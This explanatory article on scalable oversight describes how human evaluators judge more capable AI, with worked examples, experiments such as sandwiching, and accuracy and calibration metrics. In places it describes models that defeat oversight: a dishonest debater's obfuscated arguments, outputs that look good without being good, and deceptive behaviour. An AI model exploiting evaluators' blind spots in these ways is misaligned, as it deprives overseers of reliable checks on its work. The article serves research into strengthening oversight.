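# How strengthening human evaluators' reasoning affects their oversight of more capable AI systems

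## Why human evaluators of AI need help, and what kinds have been proposed

AI companies rely on people to judge what their systems produce. People compare answers during training, score them in tests, and approve or monitor the actions of AI agents after release. Scalable oversight is research on keeping these judgements reliable when the AI system is better at the task than the person judging it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also mean checking more outputs. The evaluator is the human who judges whether an output is correct or safe, and the overseen model is the AI system that produced it. Augmentation is anything meant to improve the evaluator's reasoning, such as an AI assistant or a training course.

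### How a wrong approval becomes a training signal

Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a transit system, and an AI system writes a sixty-page answer recommending one of them. An evaluator has an hour to approve or reject it. She can confirm that the tables add up and that the writing is clear. But the ridership forecast on page 41 counts passengers twice if they change lines, and the other design would win without that mistake. A transport modeller might need a week to find it, so the evaluator misses it and approves the answer. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) use transit design as an example of a task "beyond human scale" and note that waiting for real outcomes would mean a ten-year delay.

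Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method of fitting AI systems to human preferences, uses evaluators' verdicts as training data. As Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a reward model learns from these verdicts to predict how a person would score an output. The overseen model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The overseen model needs far more scores than people could supply, so each human verdict influences the scores of many outputs that no person will judge.

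Evaluators often compare two answers instead of approving one. A common method gives each answer a score *r* and models the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If our evaluator preferred the flawed transit report to a duller but correct one, training would raise the flawed report's score and lower the correct one's.

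Mistakes by many evaluators tend to cancel out unless they lean in the same direction, so a single slip may do little harm. But if evaluators regularly miss faults deep inside a forecast and favour crisp tables, the reward model will reward the tables without penalising the faults, and reinforcement learning will shift the overseen model's writing to match. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the result as rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good.

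### The forms of help

What could the evaluator have had that would have made the fault on page 41 easier to find? Researchers have suggested quite different things.

| Form of augmentation | What changes for the evaluator | In the transit case |
|---|---|---|
| AI critique | An AI system points out possible faults in the answer | A warning that the forecast may count some passengers twice |
| Subtasks | The evaluator judges smaller parts and combines the results | Separate checks of cost, ridership and risk |
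| Evidence | The evaluator sees sources, quotations or test results, with or without an AI verdict | The passenger counts behind the forecast |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and the evaluator picks the winner | An attack on the ridership figure and a defence of it |
| Changed procedure | The order of work, the instructions or the number of evaluators changes | Her own rough estimate, written down before she reads the report |
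| Training | The evaluator practises on cases with known answers and gets feedback | Old transit plans whose results are now known |
| Direct enhancement | Something acts on the person's own capacity to think | More sleep, a stimulant drug, or electrical stimulation of the brain |

AI systems produce the critiques and debates, and in most schemes the subtasks and evidence too, so this help can pass on the AI's mistakes to the evaluator as well as the benefits of its abilities. Better procedures and training don't require an AI assistant. Direct enhancement is included because it would also strengthen the evaluator's reasoning, but none of the field's founding proposals depends on it.

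A related idea is routing, which means deciding case by case whether to use the human's judgement or the AI's. Routing changes only which cases the evaluator decides, not how she reasons about them. Jain and colleagues combine routing with assistance, and in that combination the best form of assistance may depend on which cases reach the human.

### The founding proposals and what each assumes

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three schemes that might let a person supervise an AI system much more capable than she is. Each assumes something about hard judgements that may not be true.

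Iterated amplification assumes that hard judgements can be split into easier ones. A person, H, receives a question, may put smaller questions to copies of an AI system, X, and uses the replies to compose an answer. Christiano and colleagues call the team of H and several copies of X Amplify^H(X). X is then trained to reproduce the team's answers on its own, and H repeats the process with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H does all the work and X learns only the simplest answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns those answers in turn. If each question had three subquestions, five levels of splitting would produce 3^5 = 243 small questions at the lowest level, though H would do only one step of splitting and combining at a time. To save H even that work, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines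 answers.

For the transit report, the question "which design is better?" breaks down into questions about usefulness, cost and risk. Usefulness breaks down further into current ridership, capacity at bottlenecks and so on, down to whether a particular count includes people who change lines. The person also decides how much convenience to give up for a cheaper system. Nobody has to write that value judgement as a formula, because X learns it from how she combines the answers.

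The formal requirement is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies which together do 10% better than one would still give a useful training signal. Splitting up the task is more worrying. Some faults appear only in the whole answer, as when every chapter of a plan is sound but the plan solves the wrong problem. Errors can also build up. If an answer needs five subanswers and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, all five will be right only 77% of the time. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-coded algorithm to split up the tasks in their own trials, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

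In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and both train to win. The systems choose their own answers, so both may defend the same one. The method assumes the paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

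If the claim holds, debates can be short. The complete case for the recommended transit design is an enormous tree of arguments, objections and replies, but a debate follows only one path through it. The opponent challenges the passenger count on page 41, the defender has to justify it or lose, and the judge rules on that number without reading the other fifty-nine pages. The opponent needs only one unanswered flaw to win, unlike in ordinary debating contests, where a speaker loses credit for leaving any point unanswered.

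Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They model the judge as a fast (polynomial-time) check H. If one AI system can settle a question *q* by producing an answer *x* that H can check, the question has the form ∃x H(q, x), which defines the class NP. Adding an opponent's reply gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some answer *x* passes the check whatever the opponent says. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems whose known solutions take exponentially long, such as counting the primes below 2^n. In that example, one debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. The opponent says which half's count is wrong, the debater splits that half, and after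 about *n* rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test for primality.

The analogy assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs on the final step, and later work found problems even without considering human psychology. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observe that the original framework requires the honest side to simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. In their protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many. The obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 and which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises, threatens the central claim more directly. A dishonest debater can build an argument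 so long and tangled that the honest one cannot give a short rebuttal.

Recursive reward modelling keeps the RLHF set-up but gives the human evaluator help from AI agents. Leike and colleagues begin with an agent A₁ that learns a narrow task from ordinary human feedback. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps her evaluate A₃, and so on. Their example is an AI system that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and grading whole novels is slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, each of which is easier than writing the novel.

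This scheme assumes that evaluating a task with help remains easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues support this assumption with another problem from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. They add that checking a bare yes-or-no answer may be no easier than working it out, although asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier again. The transit report suggests a further difficulty. The assumption compares checking an answer with producing a correct one, but an AI system may produce a merely plausible answer with far less effort than anyone needs to check it.

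Leike and colleagues themselves also worry that the person may leave something out when dividing up the evaluation, since training may push a neglected aspect of the task in any direction. They do not know whether an assistant's small errors cause larger ones in the next agent or whether the process can dampen them. With each step, the person also does a smaller share of the evaluation and takes more of it on trust. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that the person would need tools for looking inside both the agent and the reward model to prevent deceptive behaviour.

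### The biases of the person who decides

All three schemes depend on a person getting some judgement right. Irving and colleagues discuss this dependence in terms of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic. They reason that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited in practice only by the capability of the AI systems, but they do not know whether people are above that threshold. Their suggestions if people fall short are to take majority votes, give better judges more weight, change the instructions, teach judges and have them practise, or find out which questions people cannot judge.

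*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed a research programme to address this doubt. It warns that uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias affect whether alignment methods work, and that only experiments with people can resolve them. We cannot predict how a tired judge with strong opinions will vote from a proof about perfect debaters.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when one's own judgement was correct, or to stop checking it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who over-trust automated outputs and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they miss errors. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), such people seem to do their duty but have given up independent judgement. The problem gets worse when people who supervise AI agents face one permission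 request after another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for the stage at which they no longer pay close attention to what they approve.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and remember evidence that favours a belief one already holds. Unlike belief bias, it affects which evidence a person gathers as well as how she weighs an argument. An evaluator who has always preferred trains to buses will check the bus figures more closely than the train figures. Because confirmation bias favours her earlier view and automation bias favours the AI's, the two may counteract each other. When the overseen model recommends what she already believed, both biases favour that belief, and an assistant that finds supporting evidence on request could strengthen it further.

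*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 preprint by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, extends the argument from debate to the whole process of alignment. They write that human judgements enter at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems and overseeing them in use, and that researchers have hardly examined the psychology of those judgements. They name five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much output, they are poor at counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened otherwise), and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. The 2018 proposals mainly address attention and expertise. More help with the facts would not settle a disagreement between two evaluators about how much a city should pay to spare its residents a longer walk.

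### Truer beliefs, surer beliefs and more agreement

Help can change an evaluator's verdicts in ways that are easy to confuse. She may get more of them right, state them with more confidence, or agree with the AI more often. Agreeing without an independent reason to think the AI's answer is right is called deference.

An invented example shows how an assistant can make an evaluator more accurate and more confident while she catches fewer errors. The overseen model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Working alone, the evaluator approves 60 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so 72 of her verdicts are correct. Her average confidence is 70%. With an assistant, she approves 76 of the right answers but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones. Now 80 of her verdicts are correct, the same number as if she had approved every answer without reading it. Her average confidence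 rises to 95%, and she approves 92 answers in total, up from 68.

Shi and colleagues separate these effects with two conditional probabilities. q₁ is the chance that the human is right when the AI is right, and q₀ is the chance that the human is right when the AI is wrong. In the example, q₁ rises from 0.75 to 0.95 while q₀ falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the AI is right and wrong, so a fall in q₀ becomes harder to see as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same fall in q₀ would lower overall accuracy by only two percentage points.

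## Setting up a test of whether the help works

To measure whether an assistant or a debate helps evaluators, researchers need questions they can grade immediately. The transit report would make a poor test because nobody will know for years which design was better. The evaluators must also be unable to answer many of the questions alone, and the model they oversee must get enough wrong for them to have errors to catch.

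### A task with answers that researchers can trust

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but someone still has to check that the answer key is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, took questions on law and surgery from published materials and reworded them so that a web search would not turn up the originals. Experts then confirmed that each question still had one clear right answer. Other questions required translation into Lojban, a constructed language, and these were written by one expert and checked by another.

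Mistakes in the answer key do more damage as the overseen model improves. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly, and the key is wrong on 30 questions scattered at random. About 77 of the model's answers will disagree with the key, but more than a third of those will be right. An evaluator who approves one of these right answers will seem to have missed an error.

Researchers must also keep the answer key away from the evaluators and from anyone who is still adjusting the help. If they tune an assistant until its users' answers match the key, it may work on those questions but fail on questions that have no key, which are the ones people will need it for.

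### A gap between the evaluator and the overseen model

Sandwiching is a test in which the evaluators know less than experts, whose answers are used only to score the result. Cotra (2021) proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* after considering GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had trained on so much medical text that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. People who knew less medicine than the model would have to get its best advice out of it and find a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

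Cotra suggested choosing a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then helping the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. For example, people who cannot code might try to train a programming model as well as software engineers could, or people who know only English might try to do the same for a French translation model with only a dictionary. The help could include using AI systems to explain technical terms, splitting up the problem, and training the workers.

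*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which non-experts work with a model until they believe it does the task reliably. They are not allowed to consult experts or read what experts have written. Experts then judge how well the non-experts did, and the researchers revise the method and try again. They hope to find a method that non-experts can apply correctly the first time, because no expert will be available to correct them when an AI system surpasses everyone. Evaluators therefore have to get the answers right and also recognise when those answers are good enough to rely on.

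Researchers can create the gap between evaluator and model by restricting what the evaluator reads or by choosing a model that knows more or reasons better than she does. Bowman and colleagues tried both. They restricted reading with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The evaluators had five minutes per question, while the model had the whole story. To test a gap in knowledge, they used MMLU, a set of questions taken mostly from practice exams, from high-school to professional level. The model had specialist knowledge that most of the evaluators lacked.

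When a test restricts the evaluator's access to a text, the answer key is easy to trust because any careful reader with enough time can check it. Researchers can also preserve the gap between the evaluator and the model when they test a newer model, since a better model doesn't make the evaluator read faster. But the evaluator could understand the decisive sentence if someone pointed to it, so an assistant may solve her whole problem by finding the right quotation. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that help would work when she cannot follow the reasoning.

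A gap in knowledge or reasoning is closer to the situation that worries researchers. Our transit evaluator had all sixty pages and still couldn't see that the forecast counted some passengers twice. This kind of gap is harder to control, though, because it varies from person to person and grows with each new model. The answer key also now depends on experts, and once the model surpasses them too, there is no more capable group left to check the answers.

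### Room for both to make mistakes

If evaluators working alone get 95 of 100 questions right, even perfect help can add only five points. If the model they oversee gets 98 right, there are only two errors to catch, so one lucky guess can raise an evaluator's error-catching rate from 50% to 100%.

For this reason, Recchia and colleagues chose questions so that the model answered exactly three-quarters of them correctly. In the larger of their two experiments, each participant saw 12 wrong answers among 48. They calculated that 106 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points in overall accuracy. They could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and testing whether help lets people catch rare errors would require many more judgements.

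### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

The model being overseen was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to be helpful using human feedback. Ten people recruited through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, took part, five on each task. They first answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the model anything, and they could reset the conversation to check whether it would give the same answer again. For each question they chose one of four answers and one of five levels of confidence.

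This was a simplified form of sandwiching. The participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. They also saw the right answer after each question, which no one could show them in real oversight. Bowman and colleagues showed the answers to encourage participants to experiment with strategies. Accuracy in the assisted condition rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

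| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

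On each task, people using the model scored about ten points or more above both people alone and the model's best result alone. This is called complementarity, and it's what one would hope to see if people were checking the model's claims, as the participants described doing. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts but doubt its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also asked it about each answer choice separately as a true-or-false question, with a reset in between. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to make sure they were real.

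Participants' average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those, leaving about 16 confident errors. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them, and concluded that the method was not ready for high-stakes use.

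They also left out one participant from each task. These two people scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model's best results, and the test requires evaluators who know less than the model. The exclusion makes sense, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

### A simpler explanation for the gains

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted how many messages participants sent the model before answering. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before right answers and 5.60 before wrong ones. Those who sent more than one message were right less often than those who sent one or none, and the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias* adds that accuracy was highest when they sent none. Accuracy was also lower when participants reset the conversation, the technique meant to catch the model in a contradiction.

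Unpublished data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Right answers averaged 3.61 messages and wrong ones 5.80, and each additional message was associated with about 15% lower odds of being right. Neither data set showed this relationship on QuALITY.

Long conversations may not have caused the mistakes, since people presumably ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. But if cross-examining the model had produced most of the gain, the best results would probably not have come from people who asked nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants used a simpler strategy on MMLU, answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

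A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. Suppose each person either knows an answer or guesses among the four choices. Someone who scores 57.2% alone must then know about 43% of the answers. If she keeps those and accepts the model's answer to everything else, and the model is as accurate on those remaining questions as it is overall (57.2%), she will score about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The assumptions are crude, since people often half-know an answer, and questions that people find easy are probably easier for the model too. The match doesn't prove that the participants used this strategy, but it shows that a gain of this size could arise without anyone examining any arguments.

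On QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, below the 76.8% participants reached. Even 72% is too high, because a participant would have used up her five minutes finding the answers she knew. Recchia and colleagues also think the strategy would have been little use there. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's claims, at least when checking means finding a sentence in a story.

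### Why the strategy stops providing oversight

Suppose an evaluator is given 100 four-choice questions. She knows 40 of the answers and would guess the rest, so she scores about 55 alone. The model correctly answers 28 of those 40 and 42 of the other 60, so it scores 70. If she answers the 40 herself and defers to the model on the other 60, she scores 82. That beats both the model's score and her own unaided score, but the 12 model errors she catches, out of 30, are all on questions she could have answered without the model.

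A later model correctly answers all 40 questions she can answer herself and 54 of the other 60. Using the same strategy, she now scores 94, the same as the model alone. The model's six errors are all on questions where she defers to it, so she approves every one. Her accuracy has risen by 12 points, but her error-catching rate has fallen from 40% to zero.

In general, this strategy improves on the model only by the share of questions that she knows and the model gets wrong. That share shrinks as models learn more of what people know, and the strategy does not help her find errors outside her knowledge. A researcher who looked only at the team's score, or only at whether it beat both partners in the first test, would not foresee these limits.

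### Choosing what to compare the help with

A score for assisted evaluators means little without comparison conditions, and each one rules out a different explanation.

| Comparison | What happens | What a higher score with help would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | The evaluator has the same question, time and tools but no AI | The help adds something to her own work |
| AI alone | The model answers directly and nobody checks it | The person adds something to the model |
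| Pure deference | The evaluator accepts whatever the AI tells her | She sometimes rejects its answer for a good reason |
| Consultancy with an assigned side | One AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign, right half the time, and the evaluator questions it | The help protects her better than questioning an advocate who is often wrong |
| Open consultancy | One AI chooses an answer and argues for it | The help improves on simply asking the AI |

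The unaided group needs the same tools as the other groups, apart from the help being tested. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, ten people with only web search scored 73%, about the same as participants who had also seen GPT-4's answers. Without that group, the others' improvement after seeing the AI's answer and searching the web might have been credited to the AI.

The score for the AI alone depends on how hard the researchers try to get good answers from it. Bowman and colleagues' model scored 57.2% on MMLU when asked directly and 65.6% with better prompting, so a human-AI team that scored 62% would have beaten the first score but not the second. The score for pure deference is usually the same as for the AI alone, and researchers can calculate it without recruiting participants. The two can differ in open conversation, because a model that answers a direct question wrongly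 may argue for the right answer in a chat.

Consultancy comes from 2023 work by Michael and colleagues, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But an AI system in everyday use generally chooses the answer it defends, and open consultancy copies that feature too. The term "open consultancy" comes from Roger, who in 2024 described a more demanding version in which the AI chooses a side and justifies it, the evaluator estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and training rewards the AI for a high estimate. The AI therefore gets practice at persuading people. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used an AI that chose its side but had not been trained this way, and so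 did Recchia and colleagues.

When they wrote, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model. The studies in which debate beat consultancy had mostly assigned the consultant a side. Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were themselves AI models, warn that such a consultant is a weak baseline because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. With debate, their judges did neither much better than when they answered without the source article nor as well as when they could read it. Kenton and colleagues would have counted either result as strong evidence for debate.

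### Right half the time or right most of the time

In the previous section's invented example, the model being overseen was right 80% of the time, and the assistant raised the evaluator's overall accuracy even though she caught fewer errors. If the researchers had made the model right only half the time, the same assistant would have lowered her accuracy from 67.5% to 57.5%. An evaluator who always deferred to the model would score 80% in the first test and 50% in the second.

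To find out whether evaluators can tell good arguments from bad ones, it is useful to have the AI argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. Researchers can then measure evaluators' performance on both kinds of case about equally well. Evaluators who always defer to the AI will be right only half the time, so this mix is also a reasonable test of how people would cope with an AI system that often argued for falsehoods.

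A test with an equal mix of right and wrong AI answers cannot show what happens when people oversee a model they know is usually right. Measuring the evaluator's accuracy separately on right and wrong answers lets us recalculate overall accuracy for a model that is right 95% of the time only if the two rates stay the same. They may not, because an evaluator who has seen the AI be right nineteen times in a row has good reason to trust it the twentieth time and may check less carefully. Recchia and colleagues used models that were right 75% of the time, and told participants that the AI was usually right, to study the effect of that expectation.

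When researchers assign the AI a false answer, it has to defend something it would not have said. It may do this less convincingly than it would defend a wrong answer it chose itself, especially after training that rewards truthful answers. A test with assigned answers could therefore overstate how many errors an evaluator would catch in practice.

### Recording what the evaluator believed first

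Suppose an evaluator ends up 90% sure of a wrong answer. She may have been 90% sure before the test began, in which case the help merely failed to change her mind. Or she may have started at 50%, moved to 80% after reading the AI's answer, and reached 90% after looking for evidence. Telling these cases apart requires recording her confidence at each stage. In their larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues had participants set a probability slider before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after their research.

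Bowman and colleagues could not make this comparison because their participants answered different questions with and without help. Nobody recorded what participants believed about each question before they consulted the model, so Recchia and colleagues had to infer it from the length of the conversation. With estimates recorded beforehand, they could have directly tested their explanation that people answer when they know and defer when they don't. If that explanation is right, nearly all the errors participants catch should be on questions where they were already confident of the right answer. If help improves their judgement, they should also catch errors on questions where they began near even odds.

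Evaluators must give their first estimate before seeing the AI's answer, because afterwards they can't give an opinion that isn't influenced by it. Making this estimate may itself change the result. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which human-AI teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem themselves. Every group should therefore give a first estimate, so that any benefit from making one isn't attributed to the help.

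An evaluator may also guess what the AI will answer before she sees it. Recchia and colleagues worry about an evaluator who must judge whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. She knows what the model will claim and may expect it to be right, so she could be biased towards believing it before the test starts. Researchers can ask her beforehand what she thinks the AI will say and how often she expects it to be right.

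### A checklist for the test

- Have experts check the answer key, and keep it from the evaluators and from anyone still adjusting the help.
- Say whether the evaluators lack a text, specialist knowledge or the ability to follow the reasoning.
- Run a pilot to confirm that people alone and the model alone both make mistakes, and use the number of model errors to decide how many judgements to collect.
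- Set the rules for excluding participants before looking at the results.
- Compare the help with unaided people who have the same time and tools, with the model at its best, and with open consultancy.
- Report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers, along with how often it was right and what the evaluators knew about that.
- Record each evaluator's probability before she sees the AI's answer and after every stage of help.

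## Measuring accuracy, calibration and confident error

There are several ways to summarise an evaluator's verdicts and confidence before and after she gets help, and they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 right. An evaluator first answers the questions alone, which counts as accepting the AI's answer when she chooses the same option and rejecting it otherwise. She then reads the AI's answers and the reasons it gives, and decides again whether to accept each answer.

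Working alone, the evaluator rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and accepts 60 of the 80 right ones, with a confidence of 0.7 in every verdict. With help, she rejects only 5 of the wrong answers but accepts 72 of the right ones, with a confidence of 0.9 in every verdict.

| Measure | Alone | With help | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of verdicts that are correct) | 70% | 77% | The help works |
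| Error-catching rate | 50% | 25% | The help halves her value as a check |
| Brier score (squared error of her confidence, lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.194 | Her beliefs are slightly truer |
| Logarithmic score (a harsher penalty for confident mistakes, lower is better) | 0.611 | 0.611 | The help makes no difference |
| Expected calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0 | 0.13 | She has become overconfident |
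| AUROC (whether she is surer when she is right, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Her confidence can't show which verdicts to recheck |
| Wrong verdicts with confidence of at least 0.8 | 0 | 23 | The help has made her mistakes harder to spot |

### Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right

The rise from 70% to 77% looks less impressive given that she could have scored 80% by accepting everything. Accuracy is still a common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and found that 16 reported accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same gain in accuracy can come from accepting good advice more often or from better distinguishing good advice from bad.

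Let A = 1 when the AI is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let H do the same for the evaluator. The two rates from the first section are then q₁ = P(H = 1 | A = 1) and q₀ = P(H = 1 | A = 0), her error-catching rate. Her overall accuracy is their weighted average:

P(H = 1) = P(A = 1) × q₁ + P(A = 0) × q₀.

Alone, she scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. With help, she scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. The help raises q₁ by 0.15 and lowers q₀ by 0.25, but the gain counts four times as much because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. If the AI were right on a share *p* of the questions and her two rates stayed the same, the help would change her accuracy by 0.15*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 62.5%.

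The difference between the two rates also measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones. Alone, she accepts 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a difference of 25 points. With help, she accepts 90% and 75%, a difference of 15 points. She accepts more answers of both kinds with help, but is worse at telling them apart.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these effects formally by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. Part of the loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest from failing to distinguish the cases where it is right from those where it is wrong. A simpler calculation, based on the reasoning in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), starts from how often people follow the AI. With help, our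 evaluator follows 87 of its 100 answers. She could score anything from 67% to 93%, depending on which 13 she overrides. Overriding 13 at random would give about 72%, and she scores five points higher than that. Without help, she follows 70 answers and scores eight points higher than she would by overriding 30 at random.

### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

Her judgement may still be useful if something else decides when to use it. Shi and colleagues, who applied these measures to 416 human raters, define the opportunity as the share of questions on which she is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk as the share on which she is wrong and the AI is right:

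Ω = P(H = 1, A = 0) and R = P(H = 0, A = 1).

A perfect router would pick a correct answer whenever the human or the AI had one. Its accuracy, P(A = 1) + Ω, is a ceiling for any system that chooses between their answers. It exceeds the AI's accuracy by Ω and the human's by R, so its gain over the more accurate of the two is the smaller of Ω and R.

In the example, Ω falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and R falls from 0.20 to 0.08, so the ceiling drops from 90% to 85% even though the evaluator's own accuracy rises. With a good router, a company that planned to route questions between her and the AI might do better using her unaided answers. But real routers have to work without access to the correct answers, and they improve on the AI only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Sending every question to the unaided evaluator would correct 10 errors and introduce 20.

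A further measure, excess joint error, shows whether the help has made her mistakes more like the AI's. It is the share of questions both get wrong, minus the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated:

C = P(H = 0, A = 0) − P(H = 0) × P(A = 0).

When she works alone, she and the AI are both wrong on 10 questions, compared with the 6 expected by chance, so C = 0.04. With help, they are both wrong on 15, compared with the 4.6 expected by chance, and C rises to 0.104.

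These calculations are simple because each question has only two answers. With four choices, an evaluator can correctly reject the AI's answer and still pick another wrong one. Researchers need to say whether they count that as catching an error, since switching to the evaluator's answer would not improve a router's accuracy.

### Scoring the confidence as well as the verdict

Let *c* be an evaluator's confidence in a verdict, and let *y* be 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)². The logarithmic score is the average of −ln *c* for correct verdicts and −ln(1 − *c*) for wrong ones. An evaluator who is always 50% confident gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.693.

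Both are proper scoring rules, so her expected score is best when she reports what she believes. If she thinks a verdict has probability *q* of being right, her expected Brier penalty for reporting *c* is *q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*², which is smallest at *c* = *q*. Exaggerating her confidence to impress the researchers would worsen her score on average.

Suppose an evaluator working alone is right 70% of the time and is 70% confident in every answer. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.70 × 0.3² + 0.30 × 0.7² = 0.210. With help, she is right 77% of the time and 90% confident, so her score is 0.77 × 0.1² + 0.23 × 0.9² = 0.194. Because her confidence is constant within each condition, each score equals *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)², where *a* is her accuracy and *c* is her confidence. The first term falls from 0.210 to 0.177 because she is right more often, but the second rises from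 0 to 0.017 because she is overconfident, which cancels about half of the gain.

Almost all of that improvement disappears under the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of 2.30 for a mistake at 0.9 confidence and 4.61 for a mistake at 0.99, while the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1. If the help had raised her confidence to 0.95 instead of 0.9, her Brier score would have been 0.2095, still slightly better than her unaided score, but her logarithmic score would have worsened from 0.61 to 0.73. Researchers who use the logarithmic score must also decide how to score people who say they are 100% certain, because a single mistake would give them an infinite penalty.

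Neither score measures how well an evaluator oversees the AI. An evaluator who accepted all 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 would catch no errors, yet she would get 0.16 on the Brier score and 0.50 on the logarithmic score, better than both of our evaluator's results. When the Brier score is split by whether the AI was right, our evaluator's score improves from 0.19 to 0.09 on the right answers but worsens from 0.29 to 0.61 on the wrong ones. If she had reported a confidence of 0.5 on each wrong answer, meaning that she had no idea whether it was right, she would have scored 0.25 on them.

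### Calibration and discrimination

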